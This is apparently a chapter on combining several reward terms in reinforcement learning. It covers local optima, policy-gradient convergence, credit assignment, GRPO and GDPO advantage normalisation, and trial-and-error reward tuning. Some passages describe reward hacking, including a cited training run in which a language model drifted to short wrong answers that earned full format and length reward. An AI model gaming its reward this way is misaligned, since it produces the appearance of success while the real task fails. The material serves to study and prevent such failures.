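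$$p(1-p)(h-2)$$

It is negative until h reaches 2, so each update before then makes honest attempts rarer. The model will reach that point only if practice raises h fast enough, before honest attempts become too rare.

For example, suppose each honest attempt raises h by 0.0017, so practice is complete after 1,000 of them. Honest attempts overtake the guess after about 530. The model makes 100 attempts per update, and half are honest at the start. The table follows the average course of training with a step size of 1 and a step size of 5:

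| Updates | Honest share, step size 1 | Honest score | Honest share, step size 5 | Honest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.10 | 50% | 1.10 |
| 5 | 29% | 1.44 | 5% | 1.28 |
| 10 | 21% | 1.66 | 3% | 1.31 |
| 20 | 16% | 1.96 | 1% | 1.35 |

With the smaller step, honest attempts overtake the guess after 22 updates, and their share then starts to rise. With the larger step, this would take about 50,000 updates, and by then fewer than one attempt in 30,000 would be honest. Any real training run would end long before that and produce a model that guesses.

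The weights also affect whether learning stops at the guess. If the designer raised the accuracy weight above 10, honest attempts would outscore the guess from the start. With equal weights, the practised behaviour already scores highest, so weights that avoid a wrong global optimum can still create a local one.

### A training run in which accuracy fell

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, recorded a run that resembles this example. They used GRPO to train a language model on mathematics problems, with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. The format term required a block of reasoning followed by an answer block. The length term gave full credit up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000. Over five training steps, the average rewards changed as follows:

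| | Step 35 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.445 | 1.973 |
| Accuracy | 0.258 | 0.090 |
| Format and length together | 1.187 | 1.883 |

The model's responses became much shorter, and most were soon wrong answers that earned full reward for format and length. Yuan and colleagues call this shortcut lock-in. They argue that as correct answers become rare, the groups of responses that GRPO compares contain too few correct ones to reinforce accuracy.

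If all problems were equally hard, a group of eight responses would contain no correct answer about 9% of the time at an accuracy of 0.258, and about 47% of the time at 0.090. Even a correct answer doesn't always help. Suppose a group has seven shortcuts that score 2 each and one correct answer in the wrong format. If the correct answer is short enough, it also scores 2, so all the advantages are zero. If it is 2,900 tokens long, it scores 1.5 and gets an advantage of −2.65, so the update discourages the only correct response in the group.

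A test of whether the search failed has to compare the average score of 1.973 with a score the agent could achieve. A response with full marks would have scored 3, but the model can't solve every problem, so comparing the average with 3 makes it too easy to conclude that the search failed.

A more realistic reference is a more accurate model that Yuan and colleagues trained with changing weights. With the three measures added equally, it scored 2.72 on a set of easier test problems, and the equal-weight model scored 2.65. On harder problems from the AIME competition, it scored 1.16 and the equal-weight model scored 1.94. Long solutions to hard problems often ran out of space and lost the format and length rewards. Equal weights therefore seem to have produced a local optimum on the easier problems, where a higher total was possible, and a wrong optimum on the harder ones, where the less accurate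 model had the higher total. This evidence is thin because each score comes from a single training run and the gap on the easier problems is small.

### The car that does not move

The feedback loop can also explain the parked car that a heavy collision penalty may produce, which Knox and colleagues call a "conservative local optimum of not moving". They don't report an experiment, but the indifference point shows how it could arise. If arriving earns 10, parking earns 0 and a crash costs C, driving pays only when the car's chance of arriving is above

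$$p = \frac{C}{C+10}$$

| Crash penalty C | Chance of arriving at which driving pays |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 50 | 83% |
| 990 | 99% |
| 99,990 | 99.99% |

A beginner that arrives on 60% of its trips would keep driving with a penalty of 10. With a penalty of 990, it would average −390 per trip and learn to stay parked. It would then get no more driving experience, so it could not reach the 99% arrival rate that would make driving worthwhile.

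With the same penalty, a skilled driver that arrives 99.9% of the time averages 9 points, so the test would show that the search had failed. On a road where no policy could arrive more than 99% of the time, parking would be optimal. The designer therefore needs a realistic estimate of how well the car could eventually drive.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

These failures seem to conflict with a theorem from Agarwal and colleagues, which shows that policy-gradient learning reaches the best possible return under certain conditions. The policy must be tabular, with a separate parameter for every action in every state, and a softmax must turn those parameters into probabilities. The algorithm must use the exact gradient. Every state must have some chance of being the starting state, and the step size must be at most (1 − γ)³/8, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, that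 limit is 0.000000125.

Under these conditions, an agent can't stay at a partial goal for ever. But it can stay there for a very long time. The gradient for action a in state s is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\; \pi(a \mid s)\; A(s,a)$$

where d(s) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s, π(a|s) is the probability that it chooses a there, and A is the advantage. If the agent spends 1% of its time in a state and chooses the best action there once in 1,000 visits, the gradient is 100,000 times smaller than the advantage alone would give. An excellent action can therefore have almost no effect on learning if the agent rarely tries it.

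*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) adds a convergence rate to the guarantee by proving that the gap to the best return shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. However, the bound also contains a factor that depends on the lowest probability the policy ever gives to the best action. If that probability drops to 1 in 1,000, the factor is a million.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed how bad this can get. They constructed problems with at most three actions per state, and gave the learner exact gradients, a uniform starting policy and an equal chance of starting in any state. For discount factors above 0.96 and a large enough number of states |S|, bringing the average gap down to 0.07 takes at least

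$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates, where η is the step size and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The difficulty comes from a chain of states that the agent has to learn in order. Ignoring constants, the learning time for each state is at least the learning time for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one state takes 10,000 updates, the next ones in that sequence take a million, a billion and about 30 trillion. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) explains the slow progress in terms of the best action's probability, which can come close to zero.

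In theory, the natural policy gradient avoids this slowdown. It multiplies each action's probability by an exponential function of its advantage, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The change in the log-odds doesn't depend on how rarely the agent visits the state or tries the action. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this rule gets within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, however many states there are. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the return can be as high as 100, and 20,000 updates are enough to get within 1 point of the best.

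Li and colleagues note that the natural policy gradient underlies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. Yet in Trott and colleagues' mazes, PPO never found the goal with the distance reward alone. The theorem assumes exact advantages for every action, including ones the agent hardly ever tries, but in practice an agent has to estimate advantages from its own attempts. With exact advantages, the model in the mathematics example could improve its honest solutions without writing any, but a real model learns nothing about solutions it doesn't attempt.

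Another difference is where episodes start. A language model always starts from a prompt, so it reaches the last steps of a correct solution only by writing the earlier ones. A robot usually starts in a few standard positions. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether their guarantee holds when episodes never start in some states, because d(s) can then become tiny for the states that matter. On the curved track, starting some episodes beyond the bend would let the agent learn the last stretch first, which could make the detour worthwhile.

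Neural networks also break the tabular condition, because a change that improves one behaviour can make another worse. Schaul and colleagues studied this with two tasks, each with two actions, and a policy in which the tasks share one parameter. (The tasks are separate situations, not terms added up within one attempt.) Let J₁ and J₂ be the chances of success on the two tasks, and write g₁ for J₁(1 − J₁) and g₂ for J₂(1 − J₂). Exact policy-gradient learning then changes the second chance at the rate

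$$\frac{dJ_2}{dt} = g_2\,(2g_2 - g_1)$$

and the first at the same rate with the subscripts swapped. The second task therefore gets worse whenever g₁ is more than twice g₂. When J₁ is 0.5 and J₂ is 0.1, the rates are +0.10 for the first task and −0.006 for the second. The agent gets worse at the task it already does badly, and then has to learn it from an even lower level once it has mastered the other.

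When the agent has mastered one task and fails completely at the other, some small changes still improve the return, so this point is not a strict maximum, but learning near it is very slow. With eight tasks, the agent went through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before. The long plateaus disappeared when Schaul and colleagues gave each task its own network, or when the agent collected its training data by choosing actions uniformly at random.

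## Which action earned which reward

An agent can reach the full goal during training and still not learn to repeat it, because the learning algorithm has to work out which actions led to the reward. This is the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome.

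When a reward has several terms, it is harder to tell which actions earned it and which terms they improved. A robot that reaches a marker on step 300 has taken 300 actions, and the arrival bonus doesn't show which of them mattered. An advantage of +6 for one action also doesn't show whether that action improved the robot's speed, its posture or its energy use.

Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of an agent that must pick up a key long before it reaches the door the key opens. Most methods use closeness in time as a rough guide to credit, so they reinforce the last few steps before the door, even if picking up the key was the only decision that mattered.

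### The argument that shaping terms crowd out the task

An agent trained on a mixed reward may learn mostly from the shaping terms, because they arrive immediately while the task reward comes late. Learning algorithms discount later rewards and estimate them less reliably. The signal for an early action may therefore consist mostly of shaping rewards, even if the designer gave the task reward a large weight.

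The task reward comes late in many settings. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites software agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If the only reward is for fixing the bug, it arrives at the end of the attempt. But some task rewards are dense. Jeon and colleagues' humanoid earned its task reward at every step for matching a commanded speed.

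Shaping terms usually give their reward immediately, but language models are a common exception. When a model writes a single answer, its scores for accuracy, format and length normally all arrive at the end, so delay does not explain a conflict between those terms.

### How discounting can reverse the ranking

Suppose a robot earns 150 points for arriving at a marker on step 300, which ends the episode. It can also stand still and earn 0.1 points per step for 1,000 steps. The two returns are

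$$\text{arriving: } 150\,\gamma^{300} \qquad \text{standing still: } 0.1 \times \frac{1-\gamma^{1000}}{1-\gamma}$$

Without discounting, standing still simply earns 0.1 × 1,000.

| Discount factor | Arriving | Standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 150 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 111 | 63 |
| 0.99 | 7.4 | 10.0 |

The weights are the same in every row, but the best policy changes when the discount factor drops below about 0.992. At 0.99, standing still earns the highest return even though it isn't the intended behavior, as with Gupta's mountain car, so more exploration can't help.

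Designers often accept a lower discount factor because it makes returns less noisy, which makes learning easier. If the reward on each step varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the total over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of 31.6. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces that to 7.1, but it also removes about 95% of the arrival bonus's value at the start.

### Why distant rewards are harder to estimate

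At a discount factor of 0.999, arriving is the better policy, but the learner may still favour standing still. PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to estimate V, the expected return from each state. After each step, the algorithm calculates how much better the result was than the critic predicted:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A common way to estimate the advantage then adds up these surprises, with less weight on later ones:

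$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1, and 0.95 is a typical value. Lowering it reduces noise but makes the estimate depend more on the critic.

Early in training, the critic knows nothing about the marker. If it predicts zero everywhere, each surprise equals the reward on that step. For the first action of a successful walk, the arrival bonus then contributes

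$$150 \times (0.999 \times 0.95)^{300} \approx 0.00002$$

When the agent stands still for a whole episode, its first action has an estimated advantage of about 2.0. The true returns of the two behaviours are 111 and 63, so the estimates rank them in the wrong order.

This error shrinks if the robot keeps reaching the marker. The critic's value estimates rise first for states near the marker, then for the states leading to them, and so on back to the start. But if the early updates make the robot stand still, it stops reaching the marker and the critic never gets the data it needs to correct the error. Setting λ to 1 would count the bonus in full, apart from discounting, but would make the estimates much noisier. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the general effect as a signal that becomes diluted over time and only weakly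 reaches distant states.

### Separate critics for early and late rewards

Some robotics researchers train one critic on the late task rewards and another on the dense shaping terms. *RobotKeyframing* (Zargarbashi, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used this method to train a four-legged robot to reach given positions or postures at given times. The robot received its task reward only at those times, but received rewards for natural, smooth movement at every time step.

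A single critic has to predict the sum of all these rewards. If the dense terms give 0.1 per step, they add up to 5 points over 50 steps and 10 over 100, while a one-time task reward stays the same size. The balance between the dense terms and the task reward therefore changes with the length of the task, and a designer may have to adjust the weights for each length.

Zargarbashi and colleagues trained a robot with either one critic or two separate critics, and tuned the reward weights for each setup on targets 25 to 50 steps away. They then kept those weights for targets 50 to 75 and 75 to 100 steps away. The robot learned about as fast as before with two critics, but its rewards rose much later with one.

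The result doesn't show that separate critics assign credit better. If both critics were exact, their values would add up to those of a single exact critic:

$$V_{\text{task}}(s) + V_{\text{dense}}(s) = V_{\text{total}}(s)$$

Splitting the critic can help only by reducing estimation errors or through what is done to the advantages afterwards, because the separate advantages otherwise add up to the one a single critic would give. Zargarbashi and colleagues divided each reward group's advantages by their own standard deviation before adding them. This raises the effective weight of a group whose advantages vary little, so part of the benefit may have come from reweighting.

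*GUIDE* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids that reweighting by adding the weighted advantages from two critics and normalising only the total. For a robot walking through mazes, it gives reaching the goal position a weight of 3 and progress toward it a weight of 60. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) reports that a single critic made it hard to learn effective motions, so it uses a separate critic for each of four groups of rewards.

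*Critic Architecture Matters* (Yardımcı, 2026) compared a humanoid trained with two critics to one trained with a single critic. When standing, the two-critic humanoid reached its targets 3.5 times faster. However, each was trained only once, and the runs also differed in their update rule, curriculum, arm and finger control, and reward weights. Yardımcı concludes that establishing the critic's effect would require an experiment that changes only the critic.

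### A discount factor for each soccer reward

A designer can also give each term its own discount factor. In the marker example, a factor of 0.999 for arriving and 0.9 for standing still would make the two behaviours worth 111 and 1. The standing bonus would still count in the short term, but hundreds of future bonuses would no longer add up.

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, tried this in simulated two-against-two soccer. Agents earned sparse rewards for scoring and lost points for conceding. Two dense terms rewarded a player for moving toward the ball and for sending the ball toward the opponents' goal. With weight α and discount factor γ for each term j, the objective was

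$$J = E\left[\sum_j \alpha_j \sum_t \gamma_j^t\, r_{j,t}\right]$$

The researchers tuned these numbers automatically by training 32 agents together and comparing their match results. When an agent's expected win rate against another fell below 47%, the weaker agent could copy the stronger one's network and settings, with random changes to the settings. Weights that helped agents win therefore tended to spread, even if they lowered the shaping rewards.

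The weight on the reward for moving toward the ball soon fell, and that reward's discount factor evolved to favour the short term. The agents developed increasingly long horizons for goals and for moving the ball toward the goal. Their play changed from chasing the ball to spreading out and making long passes.

Agents with separate discount factors reached an expected lead of 0.2 goals over the evaluation teams after 15 billion steps, while otherwise similar agents with a shared discount factor needed 35 billion. The agents with separate factors ended up with a smaller lead, but they had the highest rating in a tournament between all the trained agents. The evidence that separate factors speed up learning is therefore clearer than the evidence that they improve final play.

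Separate discount factors can also make an agent's preferences change over time. Suppose an agent can have either a ball-touching bonus of 1, with a discount factor of 0.9, or a goal reward of 0.8, with a discount factor of 0.999, that is available ten steps after the bonus. Twenty steps before the bonus, the goal is worth 0.78 and the touch 0.12, so the agent prefers the goal. At the moment of the touch, the goal is worth 0.79 and the touch 1, so the agent prefers the touch.

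### A correct answer with a negative advantage

Suppose a language model writes two responses to the same math problem, and each receives scores for accuracy, format and length. The first is correct but badly formatted and too long, so its reward profile is (1, 0, 0). The second is wrong but well formatted and short, so its profile is (0, 1, 1).

At equal weights, the correct response totals 1 and the wrong one totals 2. GRPO subtracts the mean of 1.5 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.5, which gives them advantages of −1 and +1. The update makes every token of the correct response less likely, including the reasoning that solved the problem, and makes the wrong response's reasoning more likely even though it earned nothing for accuracy.

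Yuan and colleagues recorded a run in which shortcuts with the profile (0, 1, 1) became dominant. Raising the accuracy weight above 2 would prevent the reversal here, because the correct response would then score higher. But every token in a response would still receive the same advantage, so a model that solved the problem but broke the format at the end would get no indication that only the ending was wrong.

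### What GDPO restores

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues developed at NVIDIA, normalises each term separately before adding the results. For response j, the advantage is

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

where r_k contains the group's scores on term k and w_k is its weight. This is close to the correction that Ichihara and colleagues used for translation. GDPO then normalises the advantages again across the whole training batch, so that they do not grow with the number of terms.

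The method fixes a loss of information in GRPO. Suppose one of two responses fails both of two pass-or-fail terms, while the other passes one. GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. If the second response passes both terms instead, the advantages are still −1 and +1, because GRPO divides the larger difference by a larger standard deviation. GDPO gives −1 and +1 when the response wins on one term and −2 and +2 when it wins on both. (These are the values before the batch normalisation, which rescales them all equally.)

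*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that when GRPO adds up the reward terms before normalising, it treats responses with the same total identically, even if their scores on the individual terms differ. Normalising each term separately usually distinguishes them.

It does not help the correct math response, however:

| Profile | Accuracy | Format | Length | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
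| (0, 1, 1) | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The wrong response still scores higher on two terms and lower on one, and adding more responses to the group rarely changes which of the two ranks higher. Passing a term instead of failing it raises the GDPO advantage by 1 divided by the term's standard deviation. A pass-or-fail term has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so format and length together give the wrong response a lead of at least 4. In a group of eight, accuracy reduces that lead by at most 3.02, when only one response is correct. With equal weights, GDPO therefore always ranks (0, 1, 1) above (1, 0, 0) in a group of that size.

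If only one response in a group of 16 is correct, it can gain 4.13 from accuracy. That could put it narrowly ahead if about half the responses passed each of the other terms. GDPO makes rare successes count for more, but whether that reverses the ranking depends on how the rest of the group scored.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which two responses score (1, 0) on the two reward terms and a third scores (0, 1). All three total 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. The paper states that GDPO would give them nonzero advantages, but GDPO's formula also gives zero, because each response's normalised scores on the two terms are equal and opposite.

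*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of cancellation by discarding responses whose terms conflict. The stricter version of its filter drops any response with a positive advantage on one term and a negative advantage on another. In the math example, it would drop both responses, so the update would no longer discourage the correct answer, but it wouldn't reinforce it either. The method outperformed GRPO and GDPO on tool calling and on combining helpfulness with safety.

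### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on calling software tools, with five training runs for each method. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 30.2% accuracy and used the correct format 76.3% of the time. GDPO raised these figures to 32.8% and 80.7%. The gains for a 3-billion-parameter model were smaller, at 1.7 percentage points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

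A simpler fix would be to stop dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO, which also gives a larger advantage to a response that earns reward on two terms. But with this change, the smaller model called tools about as accurately as with standard GRPO and never used the required format.

The second test rewarded models for solving math problems in at most 4,000 tokens. On the AIME competition problems, GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO but still scored below the original models:

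| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

Across three models and five sets of problems, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, less accurate in four, and tied in one. It produced fewer overlong responses in all 15. With both methods, the smallest model learned to stay within the length limit in about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell. Its accuracy later recovered more with GDPO than with GRPO, and with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

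Adding a gate to GDPO, so that the 7-billion-parameter model earned the length reward only for correct answers, raised its AIME accuracy to 57.7%, above the original model's. It also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. In the example with two responses, this gate would reduce the wrong response's profile to (0, 1, 0), tying it with the correct one. Gating the format reward as well would put the correct response ahead.

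Separate normalisation can also magnify trivial differences. If three responses score 1.00 on format and a fourth scores 0.98, the fourth gets −1.73 on that term. The only correct answer in a group of four gets +1.73 for accuracy, so a difference of 0.02 in format counts as much as solving the problem. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAW* that this becomes a problem once a model has nearly mastered a term and the remaining differences are only noise. In their tool-calling test, GDPO beat GRPO by 1.3 percentage points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but lost by 0.7 points on a 3-billion-parameter one.

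GDPO also doesn't solve the problem of assigning credit across time. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) points out that GDPO adds up the rewards from individual turns of a conversation before normalising them, and the sum doesn't show which turn earned which reward. Zhang's survey describes the result in long tasks, where one wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions that follow it.

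### Sending each reward to the tokens it judges

When different parts of an output earn different rewards, a designer can apply each reward only to the part it measures. *PartPO* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that takes a cloud of 3D points and writes a program to rebuild the object. The program names the object on one line and builds each part, such as a chair leg or a seat, in its own labelled block of code.

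With a single reward for the whole shape, a misplaced backrest lowers the advantage of the code that built perfectly good legs. PartPO therefore uses three kinds of reward. The score for a part goes only to the code that built it, the score for recognising the type of object goes to the line that names it, and the score for the whole shape goes to every token. If token t belongs to part k, its advantage is

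$$A_t = A_{\text{shape}} + 0.35\,A_{\text{coverage},k} + 0.35\,A_{\text{position},k}$$

The coverage score measures how much of the true part the model has built. The position score measures whether the generated part lies on the real object, so it penalises extra or misplaced pieces.

Zhang and colleagues compared versions of the reward on 385 lamps and tables. They measured shape error as the distance between points on the generated surface and points on the target surface, so lower numbers are better.

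| Training reward | Shape error |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.71 |
| Whole shape only | 4.19 |
| All three, summed for every token | 3.63 |
| Whole shape and parts, each sent to its own tokens | 3.13 |
| All three, each sent to its own tokens | 2.72 |

The extra rewards reduced the error from 4.19 to 3.63 even when every token received their sum. Sending them to the right tokens reduced it further, to 2.72, without any new information about the shape. It also raised the share of programs that ran successfully, from 94.0% to 99.3% for lamps and from 93.2% to 99.6% for tables.

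Some of this improvement may come from scaling, because PartPO normalises each kind of reward separately, while the summed version combines them before normalising. The shape error also covers only programs that ran. All the results come from one base model and one programming format, but they are the most direct evidence here that the same rewards can work better when training takes into account what each one measures.

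The method relies on output with clearly labelled parts. The correctness of a math answer may depend on every line of the reasoning, so no block of tokens is the obvious one to receive the accuracy reward. A format reward is easier to place if the error is a missing tag at the end.

### When dense terms help

Designers add dense terms because they make credit assignment easier, which is the main objection to the argument about crowding out. A reward for moving closer to the marker arrives right after the step that earned it, so the learner doesn't have to trace the arrival bonus back through 300 actions. In the soccer experiment, agents with dense rewards quickly began to beat a team that moved at random, well before agents without them did.

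Both effects follow from a simple model of one decision. Let ΔF be the immediate shaping reward that an action gains over the alternative, and let ΔT be the task reward it gains later. If the learner detects only a share c of the later gain, it estimates the total as

$$\Delta F + c\,\Delta T$$

Early in training, c may be close to zero. If a step toward the marker earns 1 point at once and adds 5 points of expected task reward, the learner favours that step even when c is zero. But if the robot has to step back to get around an obstacle, the step back might lose 1 point of progress and still add 5 points later. The learner then favours it only when c is above 0.2.

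Dense terms have the greatest effect when the late reward is hard to learn from, helping if they favour the same actions as the late reward and doing harm if they favour different ones. Once the learner can estimate the late reward well, the dense terms are less useful, which is one reason to fade them out during training.

The progress term in *GUIDE* shows how a designer can reduce the conflict. In a maze, it measures distance to the goal along the corridors, so a robot can earn reward for progress even while its straight-line distance to the goal increases. The term also gives reward only when the robot gets closer to the goal than it has been before, so walking back and forth earns nothing.

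For some tasks, learning may fail entirely without this kind of help. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) trained a humanoid to stand up after a fall. Without the balance rewards, the extra balance data for the critic and the gradual increase in difficulty, the robot stayed on the ground in every episode. With all three, it stayed on the ground in 6.7% of episodes. The experiment removed all three at once, so it doesn't show how much the balance rewards contributed.

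A designer can check whether a dense term favours the right action by measuring that action's effect directly. According to Zhang's survey, this requires restoring the exact situation that preceded the action, running both the action and an alternative many times under the same conditions, and comparing the average task reward. This is straightforward in a simulator, but a language-model agent may have changed files or web pages, and feeding it the same text again doesn't undo those changes.

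Records of past attempts can't always replace this test. Zhang constructs two worlds that produce identical records, but the same action raises the expected reward by 0.5 in one world and lowers it by 0.5 in the other. The difference depends on a condition missing from the text.

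## Tuning weights by trial and testing terms by removal

Designers usually choose the weights in a reward by trial and error rather than by calculation. They start with a guess or a published reward for a similar task, train an agent, watch what it does and change whichever weight seems to be causing a problem. If a walking robot shuffles to save energy, they lower the energy weight and train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

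Each trial tests the whole system, so it can expose effects that nobody predicted. But the result also depends on the learning algorithm, its settings, the random starting point and the test conditions, so a designer may adjust a weight to fix a problem that has another cause. The book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent that kept failing questions that needed several searches because it ran out of turns. Raising the limit to four turns added about 15 percentage points on those questions, with no change to the reward.

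### A grid with food and water

Booth and colleagues studied trial and error in a small task called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner of a grid and water in another, and walls block some moves. On each of 200 steps, the agent moves, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty, and it prevents hunger for one step. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and must then go back to the water. Performance is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

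A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The task measure is [0, 0, 1, 1], in that order.

The researchers chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and left out rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water. For each of the remaining 5,196 rewards they trained ten Q-learning agents, then ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent fed during training. They changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked the rewards again:

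| Setting changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

The correlation is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of rewards and −1 if they disagree on every pair. At 0.07, ignoring ties, they agree on about 53.5% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. For example, agents trained on [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] were fed for roughly 94,000 of 400,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 with 0.99.

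Some of this disagreement is unrelated to learning, because changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal. But that doesn't explain the low correlation for the learning rate. Noise in the ten training runs probably lowers all four figures somewhat.

Most of the 5,196 rewards are also ones that no designer would try. Booth and colleagues therefore repeated the test with four learning algorithms and 107 rewards written by people, all valid in easy layouts. The correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

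### Rating states one by one

The handwritten rewards came from 30 people at four American research universities, more than half of them PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a bonus for the ten best agents. Every available algorithm could learn from the task measure alone, yet 97% of the participants shaped the reward. Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards.

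Booth and colleagues then calculated the optimal policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the task as the true optimum. In the easiest layouts, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) passed. With the food and water as far apart as possible, only 14 (47%) did.

One participant, P25, gave the best state, being neither hungry nor thirsty, a reward of 1 and the worst state, being both, a reward of −1. P25 also considered avoiding thirst more important than avoiding hunger, and the resulting reward was [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. Each number looks sensible by itself, but the agent maximises total reward over time, and it can earn 0.3 on every step by staying at the water.

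In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps from the water. If the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, it can eat for ten steps on average, the last of which leaves it thirsty. The whole round trip earns

$$\underbrace{9(0.3)}_{\text{walk out}} + \underbrace{9(1.0) - 0.35}_{\text{eat}} - \underbrace{9(1.0)}_{\text{walk back}} + \underbrace{0.3}_{\text{drink}} = 2.65$$

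The trip takes 29 steps, and drinking for 29 steps would have earned a reward of 8.7. About 61% of trips turn out even worse, because the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food. The optimal policy is therefore to drink forever and never eat.

The same calculation works for any reward in this task. The table compares drinking for ever with going back and forth between water and food, where the agent turns back whenever it becomes thirsty. All figures are averages per step:

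| Reward | Drink for ever | Go for food 3 steps away | Go for food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task measure, [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| P25, [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| P23, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

Booth and colleagues also found that another participant, P23, wrote a reward that works when the food is close but fails when it is far. A designer who tested it only with the food close would see the agent eat as intended.

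Most participants (83%) rated the states by how good each one seemed. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards.

They also looked for overfitting, where a reward works well with one algorithm but badly with others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that clearly beat their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. P20, for example, dropped a reward that gave 138,092 fed steps with one algorithm and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 1,031.

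The 68% may be too high. A discarded reward had to win by only 20,000 steps out of a million and had three algorithms to do it with, so some of these wins were probably luck. The study also covers a single small task with an exact measure of success, which many real tasks lack. An hour is much less than a designer would normally spend.

### How precise the weights have to be

Some rewards work with a wide range of weights. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained 517 policies, most of them for a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The reward combined a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for the finger's distance from it and an optional penalty for effort.

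Without the effort penalty, every bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 led to 100% success, although the largest weights slowed learning. Varying the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 also made little difference to success. The effort weight had to be chosen more carefully, because when it was above 10, the arm could no longer do the task under three of the four effort formulas.

The arm could collect this bonus only once per trial. In a second task, it had to follow a moving target and earned the bonus on every step that its finger stayed inside the target. A weight of 8 then gave worse tracking than no bonus, while weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well.

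These results don't contradict Booth and colleagues, because Selder and colleagues judged finished policies, while Booth's rankings also reflect how fast the agents learned. The arm experiments used only sensible signs for each term. They also did not compare learning algorithms, so a range of weights that works well there might fail with a different algorithm.

*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* measured this dependence. In a simulated moon landing, it tested 100 values of a reward weight against 100 values of a training setting such as the learning rate, with ten training runs for each combination. The best weight on distance to the landing pad changed a lot with the settings, but the best weight on tilting hardly changed.

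An automatic search then tuned the weights, the settings or both. With one algorithm, a simulated humanoid had a median distance score of 3,273 at the default values. Tuning only the weights raised it to 5,284, tuning only the settings to 4,881, and tuning both to 6,033. On two easier tasks, tuning both was not clearly better than tuning just one.

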